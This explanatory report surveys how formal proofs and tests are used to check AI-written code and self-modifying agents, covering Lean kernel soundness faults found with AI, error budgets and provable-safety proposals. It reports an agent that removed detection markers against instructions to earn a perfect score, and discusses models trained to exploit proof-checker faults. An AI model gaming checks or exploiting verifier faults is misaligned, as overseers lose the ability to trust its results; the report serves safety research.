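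A specification can also assume too much. This function needs the precondition that k is smaller than the length of the list. If the specification also includes a condition that contradicts this, such as that the list is empty, no input satisfies both, so every program meets the specification. In a long file, such a contradiction may be spread over several definitions.

Sometimes a proof establishes a different statement from the one people intended. Bursuc and colleagues used models to translate specifications between languages, and the translations could lose conditions. They inspected five randomly chosen machine-checked successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so roughly a quarter of the successes proved something other than what the original task required.

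People make these mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications to be arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In the first run, GPT-5.4 produced valid specifications for 136 of the problems and Claude for 147. With a page of general advice that Claude had drafted from its own earlier errors, GPT-5.4 rose to 140 and Claude to 157. Claude's final score was 97.5%, compared with o3's 52.3% on VERINA a year earlier.

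These figures probably overstate how well the models did. A second instance of the model that wrote each specification judged it, and both instances may well misread a description in the same way. Sosso and colleagues looked through Claude's output for obvious errors, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the faults in its own references. VERINA was stricter, since it compared each specification with a reference that at least two people had reviewed.

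Several methods can catch a bad specification before anyone relies on it:

- Tests of the specification. VERINA's test suites contain wrong answers as well as right ones, including the 1, 2, 4, 4 above. A good specification must reject each of them. VERINA has a median of 12 such negative tests per problem, most of them made by changing a correct example slightly.
- Random testing. A program can generate many cases automatically and look for one that exposes a gap. Applied to CLEVER, a method of this kind flagged 18 references, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak.
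- An attempted proof. The agents in Sosso and colleagues' audit could report that a theorem was impossible to prove, and had to support this with an argument or a counterexample. This uncovered most of the 80 faulty references.
- A second specification. If two authors formalise the same description independently and someone proves the results equivalent, a slip by one of them will show up.

CLEVER relies on the last of these, and the audit shows its limits. Suppose the description asks for the position of the largest number in a list. One author may require the first such position, while another allows any. Both readings are reasonable, but they differ when the largest number occurs twice, so they cannot be proved equivalent. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the admissible readings of 105 problems, and only 15 of its 290 candidates matched the reference. The method can also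 accept meaningless specifications, because two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent.

All these checks compare the specification with something else that a person or a model has produced. They can show that the two differ, but a person still has to decide which is right. This takes a minute for a function that removes one element from a list. A specification for the software that confines a successor would need far more negative tests, including some written by people who try to think like the successor.

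### Faults in the checkers

The simplest ways to fake a proof don't require tampering with the checker. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. A model can also assume something false or add a convenient axiom. Bursuc and colleagues blocked such tricks automatically after seeing some of them in their experiments. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) counts a problem as solved only if a separate review finds no gaps and no axioms beyond those the benchmark allows.

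A fault in the kernel is more serious, because the review relies on the kernel. A single such fault, called a soundness fault, lets someone derive a contradiction and so "prove" that any program meets any specification. In 2026, AI-assisted searches found seven faults in the kernel of Rocq, the system used for CompCert's proof, and several in Lean's.

Lean's developers already had a tool, comparator, for checking proofs from untrusted sources. According to Lean's reference manual, comparator first builds the proof in a sandbox, since a Lean file can contain programs that run during the build. It then exports the finished proof, checks it again with the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem matches the statement the user wanted. Other programmers have also made independent checkers, either from scratch or by adapting the official one. The most important are nanoda, written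 in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean.

| Fixed in | Found by | Which other checks caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator |
| Lean 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | nanoda, but only in its latest version |
| Lean 4.34.0, 14 September (stored answers) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda |
| Lean 4.34.0 (incomplete type check) | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
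| Lean 4.34.0 (runtime) | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |

Lean's release notes for 4.32.1 play down the first of these faults because a hostile program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where the program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The next fault drew far more attention. The Collatz conjecture, which is almost a century old, is that you always reach 1 if you keep halving a number when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July, Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof in Lean, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a missing check in how the kernel handles one complicated kind of data type. The developers had a fix within an hour of his report and released Lean 4.32.2 the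 same day.

Nanoda had a different fault instead, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, and the disproof used both faults. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account, which says Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. lean4lean would not have helped, because it had copied the faulty part of the official kernel, and neither would comparator, which used only the official kernel.

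De Moura expected more such cases. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." On 10 August, Lean 4.33.0 fixed three further soundness faults, one of which could also get past comparator unless the user ran an external checker as well.

Selsam's three faults followed in September. One was in the kernel, which stored earlier results and combined them in a way that made later results depend on the order of the queries. An OpenAI agent used this to produce two different false proofs. Another fault, in the runtime like the one the lean-zip test had exposed, was a 32-bit counter that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean 4.34.0 also blocks builds with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in them could make Lean accept false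 results.

A false proof can also bypass the kernel's rules. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a tiny "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The company found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The compiled version of a function that extracts parts of a text did not behave as the function's definition in Lean's logic required.

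These faults are unlikely to spoil a proof written in good faith. Lean's developers point out that Selsam's faults all need deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter for proofs from untrusted sources, including a certificate from an AI system for its own successor.

### More checkers, or smaller kernels

Lean's developers have responded by adding defensive checks to the kernel and promising to invest in more independent checkers. They also run the Lean Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit a checker, because a disagreement between two checkers reveals a fault in at least one of them. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that its checker can handle all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official one, so speed is not a serious obstacle. Since lean4lean is itself a Lean program, people can also prove theorems about it, and its developers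 have begun to do so.

The summer's record supports running several checkers, with reservations. An attacker then has to find a false proof that all of them accept, which is much harder than finding one that a single checker accepts. But the Collatz disproof passed two checkers, and one of Selsam's false proofs also passed the official kernel and nanoda. Checkers can accept the same false proof if one copies code from another or if their programmers overlook the same condition.

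Another reply is to put less into the kernel. The logician Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz case on his blog Machine Logic, in a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He noted that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. But Lean's kernel contains the rules for complicated data types, which is where the Collatz fault was, while Isabelle's standard logic constructs such types outside the kernel from simpler definitions. A mistake in that construction normally makes a proof fail rather than producing a false theorem.

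Isabelle inherited its design from LCF, which Robin Milner and colleagues developed in Edinburgh in the 1970s. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012) explains that the system has a data type for theorems, and only the functions that carry out the basic rules of inference can create a value of this type. Users can write proof-search programs as complicated as they like. A bug may stop such a program from finding a theorem, but it cannot make the program create a false one. The system therefore doesn't need to store the proofs, which saved a lot of memory.

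When a system doesn't store its proofs, someone who receives a certificate has nothing to give a second checker. The recipient has to rerun the producer's proof script or make the system record each step. Lean instead follows the tradition named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, in which the system produces a complete proof that a small independent program can check.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) imagines a contractor who is paid to verify an operating system but cuts corners and hides it, perhaps by tampering with the way formulas appear on the screen. Defending a proof assistant against such a person would take all the techniques of security engineering. Paulson thought this smacked of paranoia and doubted that either design had to withstand a determined cheat. That was a fair judgement about human colleagues, but four years later, AI systems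 can produce the kind of proof that his contractor would have needed.

### Models trained against a checker

An AI system could learn to exploit a proof checker without anyone intending it. Developers can train a model to write proofs by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes whatever the checker accepted more likely in future. An invalid proof that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a valid one. Exploiting a soundness fault would also earn an unusually high total reward, since the same trick works on every problem, including those that have no valid proof.

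*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a wager about this worry. Max, who is betting yes, argues that theorem proving is the best available setting for this kind of training, that commercial pressure to use it is strong, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He suspects it may already have happened with Lean, because it is unclear whether OpenAI was deliberately looking for all the faults it reported. However, Lean's release notes describe the work as adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search.

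Developers could test for the problem by mixing false statements into the training problems, since an accepted proof of any of them exposes a fault in the checker. But if they only penalized the model for those proofs, it might learn to exploit the fault only on statements that could be true. It would be safer to stop training, repair the checker and discard what the model had learned from the false proofs. Developers could also keep one independent checker out of training and use it only to decide whether to accept a finished certificate. Training would then never have rewarded the model for fooling that checker, though a fault it shares with the other checkers could still let a false proof through.

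## Experiments with AI systems that modify themselves

A model that learns from a proof checker changes only when its developers run the training. Some experimental systems instead write and install changes to themselves, so they need a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The Gödel machine requires a proof that a change is useful, but nobody has built a practical system that works this way. Most existing systems use tests instead. A few recent designs add a guarantee, either about how often the tests give the wrong result or about what a modified system can do.

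### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with benchmark tests. They argue that nobody can prove in practice that a change to such a system is useful. For example, adding a tool may help or hinder a coding agent, depending on how developers trained its underlying language model.

Each agent in their system is a Python program around a language model with fixed weights. The original agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats four steps:

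1. It chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

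A new agent does not have to be better than its parent to be kept. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

That run used SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects. Over about two weeks and 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both sets, so part of the larger gain was probably luck. Choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours those that happened to do well on them.

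Much of the improvement was real, though. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had not been used to select it. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model.

The agents could not change the model's weights, the rules of the archive or the benchmark. They ran in sandboxes with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour.

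### A perfect score without a solution

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a defect in the language model. When the input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's program put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a scoring function could find them.

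Version 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the scoring function detected nothing even though the defect was still there. Version 96 scored only 1.67 but had reduced the defect without such a trick, so a rule that kept the highest score would have chosen the wrong version.

The agents could not see the scoring function, but it relied on markers from code that they could edit. Zhang and colleagues observed more gaming when the agents could see the function. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permission limits outside the part that a system can modify. A harness is the software that passes inputs to a language model and carries out its commands.

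### Later systems

Some successors changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the system can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications.

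Other successors set stricter conditions for accepting changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) mentions two, HarnessX and Self-Harness, that check whether a change makes anything worse before adopting it. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model proposes limited edits to its own harness. Scores improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the experiment did not test open-ended self-improvement.

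*SafeEvolve* (2026) uses a similar loop for safety, for example to stop an agent from following instructions an attacker has planted in its input. It edits one component at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, so that it can attribute any difference to the edit. It also stores the information needed to undo each accepted change. However, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a rollback covers only the effects the recovery system was designed to handle. Restoring an earlier version of the agent does not recall an email the later version has sent.

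### One bad change in a hundred

A self-modifying system relies on its acceptance test over and over. Suppose each accepted change has a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance that 100 changes are all good is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of at least one bad change is about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th change, and after 1,000 changes a bad one is almost certain.

A test with a 1% error rate wrongly passes 1% of bad candidates, but far more than 1% of the changes it accepts may be bad. Suppose 950 of 1,000 candidate changes are no improvement, and the test passes about ten of them. If it also passes a fifth of the 50 real improvements, which is another ten, half of the accepted changes are useless or harmful.

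### An error budget for the whole sequence

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the errors over the entire sequence. The system starts with an error budget δ, such as 5%. If the kth candidate is no improvement, the test may accept it with a probability of at most

α = δ / (k × (k + 1)).

These amounts never add up to more than δ, because

1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … = (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1.

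The chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are not independent. The system therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, however many candidates it tests. Candidates that fail also use up part of the budget, because otherwise the system could repeat a test until it passed by luck.

One such test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on fresh tasks. The stake grows by 25% when only the new version solves a task and shrinks by 25% when only the old version does. The system accepts the new version if the stake reaches 1/α. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and by a theorem the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The first candidate needs a stake of 40, which takes at least 17 wins. The hundredth needs a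 stake of 202,000, which takes at least 55.

To see how much evidence this takes, consider a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks. Wu and colleagues show that it will accept a real improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β if the number of tasks exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

For an improvement of two percentage points and a 90% chance of recognising it, this gives:

| Candidate | Permitted error | Sufficient number of tasks |
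|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 126,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 158,000 |

The number of tasks needed grows slowly, but it is large from the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its SWE-bench agents on at most 200 tasks. With 200 tasks, the first candidate would pass the simple test only if it beat the old version by more than 19 points. The 80th would need a lead of 34 points, which is more than the machine gained in its whole run. Better tests need fewer tasks, but a system that requires such evidence will still miss many small improvements.

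Wu and colleagues measured this loss in simulations, comparing the budget with an ordinary 5% test of each candidate. The budget cut the share of runs with at least one wrong acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But in all four settings, the runs with a budget ended with lower scores and used more test data. In one setting they accepted an average of 5.0 real improvements, compared with 5.4 under the ordinary test. Almost all the wrong acceptances that the budget prevented were of changes with no effect, which do little harm. The budget is therefore worth using mainly where a single bad change could be serious.

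They also tried the method on a real image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws where the old version was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old version was right, so the system installed it. The next candidate, made by training the new version further, had looked slightly better during development. In the test, the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but not how often it errs over a long sequence of decisions.

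The 5% limit is proved, but the improvement is estimated. The proof assumes that the test samples are valid and that the system cannot alter the test, the data or the record of the budget. It also covers only the average score, so a change that raised accuracy by a point and added a backdoor for one secret input would pass.

A rule that accepts anything "not noticeably worse" than the current version has a different weakness, because it lets small losses add up. If each version may be one point worse than the last, performance can fall by twenty points after twenty approvals, even though each approval followed the rule. Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng and colleagues with studying this problem in 2021, for medical software that keeps changing.

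### Independent errors and shared errors

With a sound certificate, the risk does not add up in this way. If every version must come with a valid proof that it never writes outside its memory, none of them will, however many there are. The risk lies in the checker, the specification and the rest of the trusted base, which all versions share.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault in the checker lets bad versions through. The chance of at least one bad version in 100 is then at most 1%, compared with 63% if each version independently had a 1% chance of being bad. But if the fault exists, all 100 versions may be bad, so the expected number of bad versions can be one in both cases. The certificate concentrates the risk in a small program, which people can examine and replace. After a repair, they can recheck all the old certificates if they kept them.

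A system can use both tests and certificates. Tests can estimate whether a new version is more useful, even though nobody knows how to specify usefulness, and certificates can establish a limit that every version must stay within.

### L3M: new tools without new permissions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon, written in Lean, that proves such limits for agents that extend themselves. Every operation on files, the network or other resources requires a capability token, a value that the harness creates only if the agent has the corresponding permission.

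An agent can write a Lean program and add it to its own tools. The program must declare which kinds of access it uses. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, Lean's type checker rejects it. The harness offers an accepted tool only if the agent already holds the necessary tokens, so adding a tool gives the agent no new permissions.

Eisenach and colleagues proved several properties of the checks that the harness runs. For example, no agent can give an agent it starts more authority than its own. They also found that in longer chains, a descendant's permissions can go beyond the original agent's recorded permissions, because each agent can also pass on access to its own branches of the code repository. They therefore proved a corrected version of the obvious-seeming claim that every descendant stays within those recorded permissions.

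These theorems concern individual checks. The claim that the checks together confine a malicious program is supported by an argument and tests, but it has not been formally proved. The build process, rather than a proof, prevents agents from forging tokens. The trusted base includes Lean's compiler and the Linux kernel. The published version uses Lean 4.32.0, which predates the repairs to Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026.

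L3M is a working system, and Eisenach and colleagues tested it with Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The table gives the share of tasks solved within three attempts.

| Set-up | Solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only reversible or limited tools | 27.0% |
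| The same, without tools written by the agent | 24.3% |

The second and third rows show that the restrictions reduced what L3M could do by about a third. The gap between the first two rows has other causes, since L3M with a shell is not confined in the same way and its developers had not yet tuned it. The agent's own tools changed the result by one task in 37. The trial did not test whether agents improve over many generations.

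Agents can also propose changes to L3M's source code. The compiler rejects changes that break a proved property but accepts changes that weaken the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the agent to control the specification and the evaluation. Otherwise, an agent could remove an inconvenient requirement as easily as version 114 removed the markers.

### GenOS: replacing one part of a workflow

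Developers often want to replace only a prompt, a model or a tool. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proposes a certificate that limits how much such a replacement can change the behaviour of the whole workflow. The first step is to decide which differences matter and sort the possible results at each stage into classes. For a sorting program, the classes might be "correct", "correct but changes the original list" and several kinds of wrong answer.

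Let ε be the difference between the old and new inputs, measured by the probabilities of their classes. Let η₁, η₂ and so on be the largest differences that each stage can add when it receives equivalent inputs. Priami proves that the probability of any final outcome, as long as the classes distinguish it, changes by at most

ε + η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ.

If ε is 1% and three stages add 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the total is 4.5%. With the new part, an old workflow that deleted a file by mistake in 3% of runs would do so in at most 7.5%. The certificate does not make the old workflow safe. But Priami proves that if a sound checker must approve every program before the workflow accepts it, every accepted program meets its specification, whichever model wrote it.

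For a language model, developers have to estimate the differences by sampling. With five classes and one pair of prompts, Priami's formula requires about 750,000 runs of each prompt to estimate the difference to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The estimate is valid only if the model and its tools stay the same during the test. A harder problem is that each η is a maximum over all equivalent inputs, while sampling covers only the pairs that someone has tried, so an untested paraphrase could produce a larger change.

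Priami tested the method on six small sorting programs and 121 short lists, with probabilities chosen for the example. The experiment used no language model, so it checks the mathematics and its implementation but not whether real models meet the assumptions.

### Assurance envelopes: what old evidence still supports

After a change, developers also need to know which earlier tests and proofs they can still use. Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, treats this as a search problem. The program takes the properties that the change must preserve, the available evidence, and rules such as "A and B together imply C". It then finds an "assurance envelope", the set of evidence that requires the fewest resources while still implying all the required properties.

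In one example, the required property is that an invalid action never takes effect. Establishing this requires evidence both that the system recognises invalid actions and that its verdict controls whether an action goes ahead. A simpler method treats either piece of evidence as sufficient, so it selects only one and wrongly reports success. On a larger set of artificial examples, that method wrongly reported sufficient evidence in 135 of 267 cases. Goswami's method rechecks every selection by applying the rules step by step, and reports when no sufficient evidence exists.

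The check establishes that the conclusions follow from the evidence and the rules. It assumes that the rules are right, that the evidence still applies and that the list of properties is complete. Goswami wrote the rules and the list by hand, and such a list can be incomplete. In a version of the video game Pong, the horizontal share of the ball's speed was supposed to be at least 0.5 but was only 0.481, and all 21 tests passed because none covered this requirement.

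The software examples came from earlier work by coding agents, but Goswami did not test whether agents make better changes when they receive an envelope. Some of the evidence is also weaker than a proof. In one case it consists of running a program on all 781 sequences of up to four events, which does not cover longer sequences.

### How laboratories approve new models

At the companies that build the most capable models, people decide whether to release a successor, even if AI wrote most of the code. They rely mainly on tests, in which staff and outside evaluators measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and look for deceptive behaviour. The company usually publishes the main results in a document called a system card.

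Some developers have also begun to write safety cases, which engineers have long used for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The evidence can include formal proofs, and Goswami mentions a tool that connects such arguments to proofs in Isabelle. For example, a developer might use a proof about the software that guards the company's network connection to support the claim that a model cannot send its weights out of the network. Claims about what the model will try to do still depend on tests and expert judgement, because nobody has such a proof about a large language model's weights.

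Repeated acceptance is a problem for laboratories too. If a company approved a new version every month, and each approval had an independent 1% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance of missing at least one in a year would be about 11%. An error budget would be hard to apply here because Wu and colleagues can guarantee steady improvement only while the measure of success stays the same, and laboratories have to replace their tests as models become too capable for them.

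## Proposals to prove safety in the physical world

A company that approves a new model wants to know what the model will do to people and things outside the computer, but most of the certificates described so far cover only the software. Two papers propose proving that an AI system cannot cause particular kinds of physical harm. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call such proofs the only path to controllable AGI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of methods that also includes limits on the probability of harm.

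### Why tests might not be enough

Tegmark and Omohundro are concerned with an AI system more capable than any person, or an attacker who uses such a system. This opponent will look for every weakness that the testers missed, but however intelligent it is, it cannot get a false theorem past a sound proof checker. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" here means that the laws of physics rule out the harm, not that a judge would be persuaded.

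Tegmark and Omohundro propose building proof checks into secure hardware. Suppose a terrorist group asks an AI system to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and plans to spread the virus with drones. In the proposed design, the DNA synthesiser makes nothing without a proof that the product is safe, the drones cannot take off without a proof, and the chips do not run an AI program that has no certificate. This extends proof-carrying code from memory accesses to physical actions. AI systems may write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most certified programs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would translate them into code.

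Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why tests cannot provide the same assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A system may also recognise a test and behave differently. Conditions also change after testing. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

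Proponents also cite bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports theory over trial and error, but not formal proof in particular. Bridge engineers use approximate calculations and generous safety margins, and they still inspect their bridges.

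### Three parts and their levels

A guaranteed safe system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, needs a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier supplies a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. Each part comes in levels according to how much safety it would give if it worked:

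| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
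| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: an automatic search for failures that also uses the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give what Dalrymple and colleagues consider a strong guarantee. At level 8, the developer can stop the search at any time and know how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero. A high level in one part does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a flawless proof that relies on a trained simulator nobody understands (level 1) would establish little about the world.

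The verifier can check the AI system's outputs without examining its weights, as the Airlock does with tool calls. Once people have a good specification and a verifier that scales, checking each successor should take much less effort than checking the first system.

### A car that stops within 40 metres

Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and brakes fully as soon as an obstacle is 40 metres away. The specification requires it to stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. According to the world model, the brakes act at once and slow the car by at least 5 m/s². A car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops after v²/(2a) metres, so the stopping distance is at most

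20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

This proves that the car meets the specification. On ice, however, the brakes may manage only 2 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes

20² / (2 × 2) = 100 metres.

After the first 40 metres, the car is still moving at about 15 m/s. The proof is valid, but it relies on a world model that is wrong about this road.

The remedy is an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If the model states only that the deceleration is at least 2 m/s², it covers dry asphalt, rain and this ice, and nobody has to know the exact friction. The price is that the car must treat every road as icy. If it can see obstacles only from 40 metres, the proof now requires a speed of at most

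√(2 × 2 × 40) ≈ 12.6 m/s,

or about 46 km/h, even in July.

With a still wider model, it may be impossible to prove any useful car safe. If the brakes can fail completely, only a parked car is provably safe. If anyone on the pavement may step into the road at any moment, a provably safe car can never drive past a person. To certify a useful car, somebody has to exclude such events from the model, and each exclusion is an assumption that could turn out false.

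This also weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for insisting on proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of some axioms can be proved from them. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI system may find. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, although the proof may be far too long to find. But when the axioms describe the physical world, a missing proof means only that the axioms do not rule out a violation. For example, if the axioms allow ice on the road, they cannot be used to prove that the car stops within 40 metres, even if the real road never freezes.

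### Monitors, fallbacks and short horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world model to be wrong sometimes, so they propose a run-time monitor that compares what the system observes with what the model allows. If the two disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. For the car, a monitor that measures deceleration detects the ice too late, when the car is already braking 40 metres from the obstacle. The monitor would have to infer the danger earlier, for instance from the air temperature, and slow the car to 12.6 m/s before any obstacle appears.

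A related design lets an unverified controller drive for as long as a verified backup could still stop the car. Suppose the system checks this every tenth of a second and the speed never exceeds 20 m/s. The car covers at most 2 metres between checks, so the unverified controller may continue whenever the road is clear for at least 42 metres. This design requires no proof about the unverified controller, but it still relies on the 40-metre stopping distance from the original world model. On ice, the car would need more than 40 metres to stop, so the backup would fail even though the check had passed.

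The length of time that a guarantee covers also matters. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps relative to this model, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, the lower limit is 96.5% for an hour but only 42% for a day, though the real system may do much better. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier, but the world model's errors still add up over successive periods. If ε is estimated from tests, the 3/n rule requires three million steps without a model error, or 83 hours of driving, in conditions that match later use.

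### Can anyone build the models?

Critics have raised five main objections to these proposals. Four concern the effort of modelling the world, and supporters have answered each of them.

The most general objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified properties of its landing software, but not the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission. Supporters reply that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. This reasoning is valid, and it is why the car's model could include ice. But each application needs its own check that the bound is both true and narrow enough to be useful.

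Critics also consider the most serious threats too complicated to model. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that a DNA synthesiser with a proof that its products are safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a specially simplified cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Supporters answer that one could prove something narrower, such as that a virus cannot infect people. For this, they say, it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell by way of the proteins on the cell's surface. They admit that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would not cover DNA that does harm in another way, such as after someone inserts it directly into a cell.

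Part of this dispute comes from confusing two specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which is a comparatively modest goal. They also propose a system that rejects any sequence that could help to make something harmful to health, and the critics' objections apply to this second specification.

Another objection is that exact predictions need exact data about the starting state. Researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain. The supporters have the stronger argument here, because an over-approximation does not need such data. For example, the proof about the car does not require anyone to measure the road's friction, as long as the friction does not fall below the assumed lower limit.

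Critics granted that AI might get better at finding proofs, but they did not expect it to help as much with models and specifications before superintelligence. Supporters expect AI assistants to draft models and look for surprising consequences, while people audit the result. AI systems have since improved rapidly at proving programs correct. The dispute remains unsettled, because the critics had largely accepted that AI might improve at proofs, and faulty specifications were still common in the experiments that showed this improvement.

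### Hatfield-Dodds's rejoinder and a bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds, who developed the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one of several safety methods but objects to claims he considers inflated. A large model's weights are far beyond what verification tools can handle, and a world model, in his view, only replaces that problem with the problem of showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Supporters reply that they do not try to verify the weights. They add that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

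The replies did not persuade him. He considers it unrealistic to expect sound over-approximations that still prove something useful. He also complains that supporters cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of frontier AI to argue that it is necessary. He says that planning a run-time monitor is sensible but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That last objection applies more to the word "guaranteed" than to the design, because a proof that holds if the brakes reach 5 m/s² is useful together with a device that detects when they may not.

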